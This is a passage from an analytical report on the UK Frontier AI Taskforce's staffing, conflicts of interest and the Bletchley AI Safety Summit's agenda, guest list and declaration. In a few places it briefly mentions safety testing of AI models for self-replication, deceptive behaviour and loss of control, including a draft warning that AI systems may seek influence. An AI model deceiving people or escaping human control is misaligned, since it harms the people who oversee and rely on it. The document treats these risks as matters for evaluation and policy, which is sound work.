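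Most of the research team does not appear in the table. By mid-September Hogarth had hired ten researchers with frontier AI experience, but he named few of them. He reported that some had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind, and others at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, three research groups that try to make advanced AI safe.

### Counting the partners

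By the end of October the Taskforce had eleven partner organisations:

| Partner | What it does or did for the Taskforce |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Tests whether AI models can copy themselves and adapt without human help |
| Redwood Research | AI safety research, alongside ARC Evals |
| RAND | Policy research, on the same programme |
| Center for AI Safety | Links with the wider scientific community before the summit |
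| Apollo Research | Tests for deceptive behaviour, and work on loss of control |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity risks of frontier AI |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of effects on society |
| Faculty | How far language models help an inexperienced criminal or attacker |
| Advai | Weaknesses in AI systems and their safeguards |
| Gryphon Scientific | Consultancy in the physical and life sciences |
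| OpenMined | Software that lets researchers in different countries work on AI safely |

Two of the eleven organisations had documented effective-altruist funding. The journalistic non-profit The Citizens reported extensive funding of this kind for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the home of ARC Evals, and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* put Open Philanthropy's support for RAND at $25 million. The true number may be higher, because neither outlet examined the accounts of all eleven. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research also specialised in catastrophic risk or the control of advanced AI, a field with few donors outside effective altruism. Including them gives a looser count of five of eleven, or 45%.

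The other six worked on cybersecurity, biology, social effects, commercial AI and research software. SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) reproduces the October announcement that Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific would study for the taskforce how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and how well existing safeguards worked. CFOtech UK reports that Faculty had been a government supplier for nearly a decade, and that its work included a Covid-19 early warning system and the detection of ISIS propaganda.

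Faculty's contract also raises a conflict-of-interest question that the press investigations missed. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, had praised the Taskforce in the government's launch announcement in April, and Hogarth owned shares in the company when he became chair. He later sold them, though the department considered Faculty outside the Taskforce's scope. That was an odd description, because the Taskforce hired the company. The rules required Hogarth to stay out of any purchasing decision involving a company in which he held an interest. There is no evidence that he broke them, or that Faculty was a poor choice.

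### The links to Future Proof

Two people connect the Taskforce directly to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2021 report. Leung is the stronger connection because she contributed to the report's AI chapter. The second progress report announced her arrival from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced her promotion to chief technology officer of the Taskforce's successor.

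Leung's career is good evidence that a contributor to *Future Proof* gained influence in government. But she joined in October 2023, weeks before the summit and months after the Taskforce had changed direction, so her arrival cannot explain that change. She also had an Oxford doctorate in AI governance and experience inside a leading company, so the Taskforce would have had good reason to want her even if *Future Proof* had never existed.

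The other connection is Clifford's podcast. In June 2021, a week after the report came out, he interviewed Angus Mercer, Sophie Dannreuther and Gregory Lewis about how governments could prepare for extreme risks. They talked mostly about biosecurity. In his introduction, Clifford called work on catastrophic risk "both urgent and important", so his interest in the subject predates ChatGPT and his work for Sunak. He also knew of the Centre's ideas two years before he advised on the Taskforce, but the interview doesn't show that he acted on them.

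### What the journalists alleged

On 14 September 2023 Politico published an article headlined *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The House of Lords committee cited the article for the complaint that such fears distract from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable systems. Establishing the headline's claim would take evidence that Sunak or his ministers chose differently because of what these people told them, which a list of jobs and grants cannot provide.

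The Citizens, which supplied the list of jobs and grants, published a report on the Taskforce in October. Byline Times ran a shorter version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The Citizens described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest" but examined only four members closely: Christiano, Krueger, Clifford and Bengio.

Christiano had the most ties. He had led a team at OpenAI, and when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was working for OpenAI, serving as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens took the facts about the grant from Open Philanthropy's own disclosure. Karnofsky later became an adviser to ARC, which Christiano co-founded and which the Taskforce then hired. These overlaps are serious, and the partnership with ARC Evals mattered most to the British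 public because a board member's organisation was working for the body he advised. The Taskforce published his board membership and the partnership in the same document, but did not explain whether Christiano had any part in choosing ARC Evals.

The Citizens also pointed out that Christiano was a director of Ought, which received $5 million in 2022 from a fund connected to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that year. This adds little to the conflict-of-interest charge, because accepting a grant from a donor who later turned out to be a fraudster does not give anyone a financial interest in British AI policy.

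The Citizens itemised $2.34 million in grants to Krueger. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million of this, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. Krueger had also mentored people for 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's main careers service, and helped to obtain a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio directs. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money, which makes it sound like income, but academic grants usually pay for students, staff and equipment. They can still create a conflict of interest, since a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor.

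The case against Clifford was weaker. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in 2022, in a £130 million funding round. Clifford was on sabbatical from the firm, and Hassabis appeared in the government's announcement of the summit that Clifford was helping to organise. Someone in Clifford's position should have declared the investments. But The Citizens called him "deep in Google money" when it had evidence only of investments by DeepMind's founders, not by Google, which owns DeepMind. It also cited a lawsuit over DeepMind's use of patients' data, but a court had struck out the case and Clifford had played no part in it.

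Bengio's institute had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. He had also co-founded Element AI, which the American software firm ServiceNow bought for $230 million, and remained a research adviser to ServiceNow. The Citizens then linked ServiceNow to the Crown Prosecution Service, which had spent £9 million with a ServiceNow partner to run its IT systems. The Citizens did not explain how advice on testing frontier models could affect that contract.

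The Byline Times article also misdescribes effective altruism as a philosophy that "centres on the idea of 'earning to give'". Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. It is one option the movement has promoted, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was its most famous example. Christiano and Krueger instead worked on AI safety themselves, funded by other people's donations. This is more relevant to the network claim, because it puts a donor's beneficiaries into jobs where they can give advice. The Citizens' longer report avoids the mistake and describes effective altruism, with some sarcasm, as a movement for doing good in the most logical way.

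In both versions, big technology companies are also said to like talk of a distant apocalypse because it draws attention from the harm they do today and helps keep smaller rivals out. This may be true of some companies, but The Citizens cited no Taskforce decision that had helped them do either. The Taskforce's main demand was access to the companies' models so that officials could test them independently. This burdened the largest developers, though they had accepted it voluntarily and might have expected it to head off stricter rules.

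The investigation covered Hogarth only briefly, mentioning the government's promise to manage his conflicts, although he had the largest documented financial interests of anyone on the list. It also left out the three security officials and the GP on the board, so readers could not tell what share of the Taskforce had the ties it described.

### How the department handled Hogarth's investments

When Hogarth became chair, he owned shares in Anthropic, one of the main companies whose models the Taskforce would test. He also owned shares in Stability AI, another developer, and in Conjecture and Lakera, which work on AI safety and security. Hogarth told the peers that he had gone through every investment with the permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, and that there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to take an unpaid job.

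DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale. This appears to have protected him against a fall in price, but it also removed any reason for him to favour the companies while he waited to sell. The document also records that he arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI, and promised not to pass on inside information or take part in purchasing decisions in which he had an interest.

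He remained a general partner at Plural, which continued to invest in technology companies. The agreement kept him out of Plural's decisions about firms within the Taskforce's scope and generally barred him from a direct economic interest in them, except through collective funds in which he was only a minority passive investor. This is sensible for a part-time public role, but it depends on judging correctly which companies are within scope, and the case of Faculty shows how debatable that could be.

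The public knew much less than this in 2023. In October, Munby (2023) told the peers that she would not publish her signed agreement with Hogarth because it was commercially sensitive. She summarised the agreement's approach and offered to meet them. She also wrote that the department was still "putting in place" measures for each of his holdings, four months after his appointment.

The peers were broadly satisfied with Hogarth but not with the secrecy. After questioning him in public and Munby in private, the committee found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. It recommended that holders of senior AI posts say what kinds of safeguards they had agreed, and confirm within six months that these were in place. Its finding is the best independent check on the financial charge against Hogarth, and largely clears him. The committee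 did not investigate Christiano, Krueger or Clifford in the same way.

The committee was also more worried about groupthink than about corruption. It called the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies come to dominate the officials who should oversee them, "real and growing". It wanted the department to appoint people to argue against its policies and to publish proposed technical standards for consultation. The minister it questioned offered no stronger safeguards. Some of the warnings also came from interested parties. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told the committee that large AI businesses might use "speculative claims of AI risk" to build a protected cartel.

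### Were there other people to appoint?

Hogarth defended his recruitment mainly by arguing that few people could do the work. When he arrived in June, the department employed one researcher with frontier experience, who had three years of it. By October the team had a combined 150 years. Hogarth told the peers that private companies were offering candidates ten times what he could. The Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join.

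If this is right, even a recruiter with no interest in AI companies or effective altruism would probably have hired many people with ties to them. People learned to build frontier models mainly at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Those who studied whether the models might deceive users or escape control often depended on a few donors, because universities and governments had funded little of this research. If the government had refused everyone with such a background in 2023, it would have had very few candidates left.

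The argument works only for the job as Hogarth defined it. Baroness Harding, one of the peers who questioned him, pointed out that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She doubted that AI researchers alone could design good safeguards. Many people in Britain understood discrimination, online abuse or the use of algorithms in the benefits system, and the department had just dismissed eight advisers with expertise in these subjects. Hogarth cited Stokes-Lampard as a board member with a different point of view, and asked for patience because he had been in the job for eleven weeks.

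Lawrence, who sat beside him at the hearing, had led a group that gave the department ideas for the Taskforce, some of them about helping call centres that deal with the public. He supported a central team in principle, but argued that such a team takes in new expertise quickly and then struggles to spread it to the people who run services. He also asked why a programme so concerned with security was not in the Ministry of Defence. Ben Brooks of Stability AI welcomed Hogarth's appointment but wanted more support for smaller, openly available models. Hogarth had invested in Stability AI, though the investment does not easily explain either Brooks's welcome or his criticism.

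The Taskforce broadened a little. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project had already agreed to join on secondment in September to design tests of social effects. Chowdhury, who had long experience of harms from AI already in use, arrived in October. "Societal harm" was also one of the four subjects that the team prepared to demonstrate at Bletchley. The Citizens was therefore wrong to suggest that the Taskforce hardly considered present harms, though they came second to national security, as Hogarth had openly said they would.

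The three security officials on the board weaken the simplest version of the network claim. The director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser did not owe their posts to Open Philanthropy, and they had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They could have objected if they had thought the research programme fanciful. But the board could only advise, and the government did not publish its recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials shaped the programme or mainly lent it authority.

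### What the department left unanswered, and Clifford's later career

The Citizens asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and what the conflict-of-interest policy meant in practice for people other than Hogarth. The department answered neither question and did not comment on the investigation. An interest in OpenAI would have mattered because the company had agreed to let the Taskforce examine its models. The department's silence does not show that Christiano had such an interest, but officials could have settled the matter by publishing a declaration.

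When the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, Donelan (2023) told peers in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the new body would provide "publicly accountable" testing of AI systems. She did not mention conflicts of interest. Details about individuals remained hard to get. In reply to a freedom of information request about Clifford's interests in a later role, the government withheld some personal information and said it had not counted how many conflicts it had identified.

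Clifford's interests became a public controversy three years after the investigation, when he announced on 2 September 2026 that he was joining Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the new job a "global lobbying role" and described holding both posts as "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA spends public money on AI research.

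Officials had known since 31 July. The science minister Chris McDonald (2026) said they had judged the conflict manageable and agreed safeguards with Clifford in August, including that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September so that his new job would not "distract" from its work, but agreed to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. The department also banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic for that period. Onwurah said "questions remain" in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the arrangement.

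The job Clifford took in 2026 cannot show what motivated his advice in 2023, when his only documented link to a leading AI developer was two investors in his firm. Experienced people in a small industry often move between government and companies. But the episode weakens the department's standard answer to such concerns, that officials have privately agreed suitable safeguards. In August 2026 officials thought the chair of a public research agency could work for Anthropic if he stayed out of certain decisions, and the arrangement collapsed within days of becoming public.

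## How the Bletchley summit's agenda and guest list were set

Clifford's most visible job in 2023 was preparing the Bletchley summit with Jonathan Black, a former diplomat. The government published the summit's objectives, scope, programme, guest list and summaries of the discussions. These documents show which subjects ministers left out at first, which of those came back, and which organisations attended. They do not show who wrote the first drafts or proposed each guest, so they are better evidence of the outcome than of anyone's influence over it.

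### From "the risks of AI" to misuse and loss of control

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave the summit's subject as "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", which was broad enough to include discrimination or job losses. But it also cited a warning from dozens of experts, published the week before, that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do.

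Sunak had met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the planned summit in the announcement, and executives from Microsoft and Faculty supported international cooperation on AI. The government quoted nobody from a university, trade union or charity. The companies had access to Sunak in the weeks before he announced the summit, though the endorsements do not show that they designed it. The announcement mentions no meeting with a longtermist organisation.

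In the first week of September Clifford and Black began formal talks with other countries and some frontier AI organisations. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had met a group of civil society organisations the week before. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives:

- agree on the risks of frontier AI and the need for action;
- set up a process for countries to keep working together on frontier AI safety;
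- identify measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- find subjects for joint research, including how to test what models can do;
- show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

Before the government published its objectives for the summit, critics had complained that it was giving out too little information, according to UKTN's *Government lays out AI Safety Summit objectives* (2023). The first three objectives were explicitly about frontier AI, which settled the main question about the agenda. One risk officials mentioned was access to information that could undermine biosecurity. Biosecurity was also the highest priority in *Future Proof*, though the security officials on the Taskforce's board had their own reasons to care about it.

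The UK government published a scope paper on 25 September and last updated it on 31 October. In this paper, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials said that the summit would particularly focus on two kinds of risk:

- Misuse: someone uses new AI capabilities to help carry out a biological attack or cyberattack, develop a dangerous technology or interfere with a critical system.
- Loss of control: an advanced system does not act in line with human values and intentions.

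Officials acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate against people and automate jobs on a large scale. They wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative", so they left these harms to national governments and to international bodies that already worked on them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

This scope was narrower than that of the AI chapter in *Future Proof*, which also covered accidents and gradual changes to society, and said more about military AI than about loss of control. In 2023 ministers put loss of control near the top of the agenda and barely addressed military AI. This suggests they did not take the scope from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2021 report, though the Centre may have influenced it in other ways.

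The word "frontier" also drew criticism, because four large AI companies had used it when they launched an industry body in July. They defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, called this a "moving-target term" that would exempt existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The government's definition avoided that problem by including models that *match* the most advanced ones. Its discussion paper on AI risks gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, according to the government's explanation of the summit's scope. But older and simpler systems, such as an algorithm that scores loan applications, fell largely outside the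 definition.

### What the programme put back

By 16 October, three weeks after the scope paper, bias was on the agenda. The UK government published a programme for the first day with four roundtables on risks:

- misuse, including biosecurity and cybersecurity;
- unpredictable leaps in what frontier AI can do;
- loss of control;
- the integration of frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

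Four more roundtables covered what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do, but no roundtable was on jobs. Delegates split up for the discussions, so someone in the roundtable on misuse would have missed the one on bias.

The government's discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, published on 25 October 2023, gave more space to wider harms than the scope paper had. The government summarised the paper's main concerns as misuse, social harms and loss of control, and stressed that it was not government policy. The paper thanks eight outside reviewers. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, but another was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI. The government released two further papers before the summit, one drawing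 on intelligence assessments of generative AI up to 2025 and the other setting out scenarios for 2030.

The roundtables were less alarming than the scope paper might have led people to expect. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group on loss of control concluded that current models did not present an existential risk. Its members were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human control, but found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. They also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier AI development. The group on misuse thought that GPT-4 and similar models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers.

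The most alarming description of AI's existing effects came from the roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford. According to its summary, the risks from known frontier AI are "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, and to involve ordinary citizens in decisions. In the roundtable for scientists, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, participants also warned against concentrating power as the internet had done and asked for research on the risks of current models.

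None of the eight chairs worked for an AI company or an organisation focused on extreme risks. Three were ministers, from Britain, Canada and Singapore. The others were McLean, Schaake, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped found.

On the second day, ministers discussed deepfakes and election disinformation in a session led by Donelan. The chairs' summary from the UK government describes these risks as "already materialising" and calls for rapid action before the many elections due in 2024. The organisers also had a prominent critic, Amba Kak, speak to government leaders and company executives at that day's meeting, which was smaller than the first day's. Kak ran the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies.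 She warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

The official conclusions stayed close to the original scope. In her statement to the UK Parliament, Donelan listed misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", and credited the Taskforce's demonstrations and the discussion paper with informing attendees. Her list did not include societal harm, although the Taskforce had prepared a demonstration on that too. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and that many wanted to tackle current and future harms at the same time. It also noted that military AI was not a main subject on either day.

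### How the declaration changed

Diplomats negotiated the Bletchley Declaration before the summit, and officials hoped to agree the final wording by 25 October. Bloomberg obtained a draft dated 16 October, and *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted several passages from it. The table compares those passages with the final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

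| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Where catastrophic harm could come from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Importance of misuse and control | The source of "the most significant" frontier risks | A possible source of "substantial risks" |
| What could go wrong with control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
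| Developers with special responsibility | Those with "potentially dangerous" capabilities | Those whose systems are "potentially harmful" |

Negotiators kept the warning of catastrophic harm but toned down most of the language around it. The word "dangerous" appears four times in the quoted passages but nowhere in the final declaration, which also does not mention existential risk. The most important change was to the passage on control, because a machine that tries to gain influence is close to what many longtermists fear, while the final wording, "unintended issues of control", could describe an ordinary software fault.

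The declaration also covers more subjects than the scope paper:

| Subject | Scope paper | Programme | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Main focus | One roundtable | A possible source of substantial risks |
| Loss of control | Main focus | One roundtable | A possible source of substantial risks |
| Bias | Left to other forums | Part of one roundtable | Needs to be addressed |
| Misinformation | Left to other forums | Election disruption, in one roundtable | Frontier AI may amplify it |
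| Mass automation | Left to other forums | No session | Not mentioned |
| Human rights and privacy | Not mentioned | No separate session | Need protection |

In the declaration, the countries called human rights, fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them, but they only welcomed work on these subjects in other forums. The scope paper had taken the same position in less warm language. The joint agenda at the end of the declaration is about frontier AI. It consists of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies, including safety tests, with no separate work programme for the wider harms.

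It is hard to tell who pressed for the broader wording. Fortune (2023) reported "a flurry of lobbying" before the event. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted the text to fit the EU's AI law, but the concerns they attribute to the Commission, cyberattacks and loss of control, were already in the British plan.

The United States argued most visibly for a broader view. Before Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London on 1 November, the White House announced her message that AI safety must address "the full spectrum of risks". American officials later indicated that her emphasis was deliberate, according to press coverage reposted by the Tech Oversight Project (2024). She spoke on the day the countries published the declaration, so her speech cannot have changed the text. American diplomats may have made the same case in private, but neither the published drafts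 nor the press reports attribute particular sentences to them.

*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall, 2023) suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" were better at bringing countries together than the harms AI was already causing. This is plausible, since China, the United States and the EU could all condemn AI-assisted bioweapons without changing how they policed their own citizens. A host who wanted China's signature therefore had a diplomatic reason to focus on frontier AI, whatever he thought of longtermism.

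### Who was invited

In early October, Clifford said that around 100 people would attend because Bletchley Park was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused event, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people took part. On 31 October, the day before the summit, the UK government published a list of the governments and organisations that would attend, without naming individuals.

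| Type | Number on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil society groups | 46 | 38% |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 33% |
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | 23% |
| International organisations | 7 | 6% |

UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry participants had their headquarters in the United States. These included Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as smaller firms such as Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

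Academic and civil society groups were the largest category, but the category was broad. It included ARIA, the public research funder that Clifford chaired, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company also on the industry list. No category included a trade union.

The next table sorts the 46 academic and civil society groups by their main work. The narrow count of extreme-risk groups includes seven: the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China. The broad count adds Mila, RAND and the University of Oxford, which had all received documented effective-altruist funding.

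The narrow count of organisations focused on present harms covers the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Centre for Democracy and Technology, the Mozilla Foundation and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The broad count adds six bodies that study or promote responsible uses of technology: Harvard's Berkman Center, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Oxford Internet Institute, the Partnership on AI, Responsible AI UK and Stanford's cyber policy institute.

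| Main work or funding | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks or effective-altruist funding | 7 (15%) | 10 (22%) |
| Present harms | 6 (13%) | 12 (26%) |
| Everything else | 33 (72%) | 24 (52%) |

The funding figure is a minimum, and some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the University of California, Berkeley houses the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, but the university also employs many researchers with other interests. The list does not show which Berkeley researchers attended.

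In this category, the organisers invited about as many specialists in present harms as in extreme risks. However, few organisations worked on catastrophic AI risk in 2023, far fewer than worked on present harms, and several of the best known were at Bletchley. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained about the summit in an open letter, but only a few of them, including Mozilla and AI Now, are on the guest list. An organisation working on extreme risks therefore had a much better chance of an invitation than one working on algorithms in the workplace.

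The scope paper helps to explain this. The organisers wanted people "who have already done thinking in this area", meaning frontier AI. Once ministers had chosen loss of control as a main subject, they had good reason to invite the Alignment Research Center and less reason to invite a union. Because the guest list largely followed from the scope, it is weak evidence about who chose the scope.

The guest list included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Open Philanthropy. Of the other longtermist organisations that had advised the government since 2021, GovAI was listed by name, and the Future of Humanity Institute could have sent someone through the University of Oxford, which was also listed. The list did not include the University of Cambridge or its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

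Open Philanthropy had only one place, but its invitation matters to the network claim because it had already funded at least four others in the same category: GovAI, Mila, RAND and Oxford. The donor and its grantees attended as separate organisations, and the guest list did not show the connection. Another philanthropic donor, the Omidyar Group, which manages the philanthropy of eBay's founder, was on the industry list.

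### The open letter and complaints about secrecy

On 30 October the TUC (the federation of British trade unions) and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group sent Sunak an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and members of the House of Lords. They called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" and objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules for it.

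The signatories' examples of present harms were algorithms that fire workers, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and the pressure on artists and small businesses. They wanted the people most exposed to these harms to have an "equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterwards. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, and did not ask Sunak to cancel the event or ignore future dangers.

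In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI's future should not be left to "tech bros and politicians". Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using AI and automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias.

The charge that organisers had marginalised workers is well supported, since no union was on the guest list and no session was about jobs. Whether the agenda was "overly focused" is a matter of judgement, but two of the first day's four risk roundtables were about loss of control and future leaps in capability. The signatories' claim that civil society's role was merely "selective and limited" is less well supported, because the organisers had invited several well-known critics and two weeks earlier had published a programme that included bias, elections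 and inequality.

Journalists made similar criticisms, with WIRED portraying the summit as preoccupied with doom. Some of the organisations at Bletchley shared the campaigners' priorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked governments to begin by enforcing laws that already applied to AI. After the summit, Amnesty welcomed the declaration's references to human rights but feared they were "mere lip service", because the text did not mention governments' obligations under existing international law. Its statement appeared in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*.

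The complaints about secrecy were partly justified. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reports that the public could watch keynote speeches online, but the roundtables were private, and their chairs gave feedback in a livestream at the end of the first day. It also quotes a Dutch minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, who wanted more people "at the table to represent themselves", including from the Global South. Officials published summaries of the roundtables within days, but without identifying who argued for what, so outsiders cannot check whether companies or extreme-risk groups swayed a discussion. Privacy can help ministers speak freely, but it does not explain why the government published the guest list only the day before the summit.

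### How the organisers replied

The organisers argued that a two-day meeting could not cover every harm from AI and should focus on urgent risks that existing international work did not adequately address. Officials said in the scope paper that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or automation. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak said that existential risk was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", but that its consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised.

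Clifford also rejected the idea that the summit was about the distant future. He told reporters at Bletchley that the "short-term risks, long-term risks distinction is overblown", because companies were already training much more powerful models. Later he told a House of Commons committee that unacceptable bias was a safety risk, and that the declaration covered societal harms as well as catastrophic ones. The scope paper had treated safety more narrowly, leaving bias to other forums.

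The argument about other forums is fairly strong for international policy. The Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and a two-day summit would have added little to it. But other forums were also addressing frontier AI to some extent. The G7's Hiroshima process had produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Bletchley mainly added a wider group of countries, including China, which is not in the G7.

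The reply is much weaker for harms within Britain. Campaigners worried about unfair dismissals or automated decisions by public bodies needed the British government to act, and an international forum was a poor substitute. Officials pointed them to the AI white paper published earlier that year, but ministers had not yet responded to the consultation on it. Ministers could also have held a comparably prominent event on these subjects without changing the Bletchley agenda.

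Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he conceded that the summit's agreements contained little detail and that some complaints were legitimate. His school was invited, but his career had been in national security, so his support is some evidence that the agenda appealed to people outside the longtermist organisations.

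### The events around the summit

In its account of the preparations, the UK government also pointed to 24 consultation events outside Bletchley, involving hundreds of people and organisations. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society hosted the four main ones between 11 and 25 October. Others were for investors, think tanks and business leaders. Clifford and Donelan also answered questions from the public on social media.

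Participants at these events raised many of the subjects the scope paper had set aside, including job losses, deepfakes, discrimination, financial crime and autonomous weapons. Some argued that regulation could favour large technology companies over small ones. Officials reported broad agreement that the summit's chosen risks needed attention, but had not tried to establish whether participants shared a single position.

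The four main workshops took place too late to have much influence on the choice of summit sessions. Officials had promised that the workshops would "feed directly into the summit planning", but they published the programme on 16 October, only a few days after the Turing and British Academy workshops and before the techUK and Royal Society ones. They also had a draft of the declaration that day. Ideas from the workshops could still influence the discussions and the declaration's final wording.

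Campaigners had their own event, the AI and Society Forum, in London on 31 October, where the organisers of the open letter spoke. According to The Star's *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023), Harris invited several research groups to a closed meeting at the American embassy on the summit's first day, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Some British executives and politicians thought Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak.

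### What the summit produced

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join until October 2024. Chile signed although it was not on the list. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Britain also announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa, which served the objective of using AI for good.

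Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which was to test frontier models and study their risks. Harris announced a similar American institute. The British institute's first task was to have tests ready for the next generation of models, due in 2024. Its remit covered risks ranging from social harms, including bias and misinformation, to loss of control. This was broader than the scope paper, but the announcement did not commit the institute to dividing its effort equally among these risks.

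The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) names Bengio as the scientist commissioned to lead it. British officials already knew him because he was advising the Taskforce. But each participating country could nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which let governments with different priorities question the conclusions.

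Fewer countries took part in the agreement on testing, which involved ten countries and the EU but not China. The companies taking part were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments and companies wanted models tested before and after release, with tests covering national security, public safety and harm to society.

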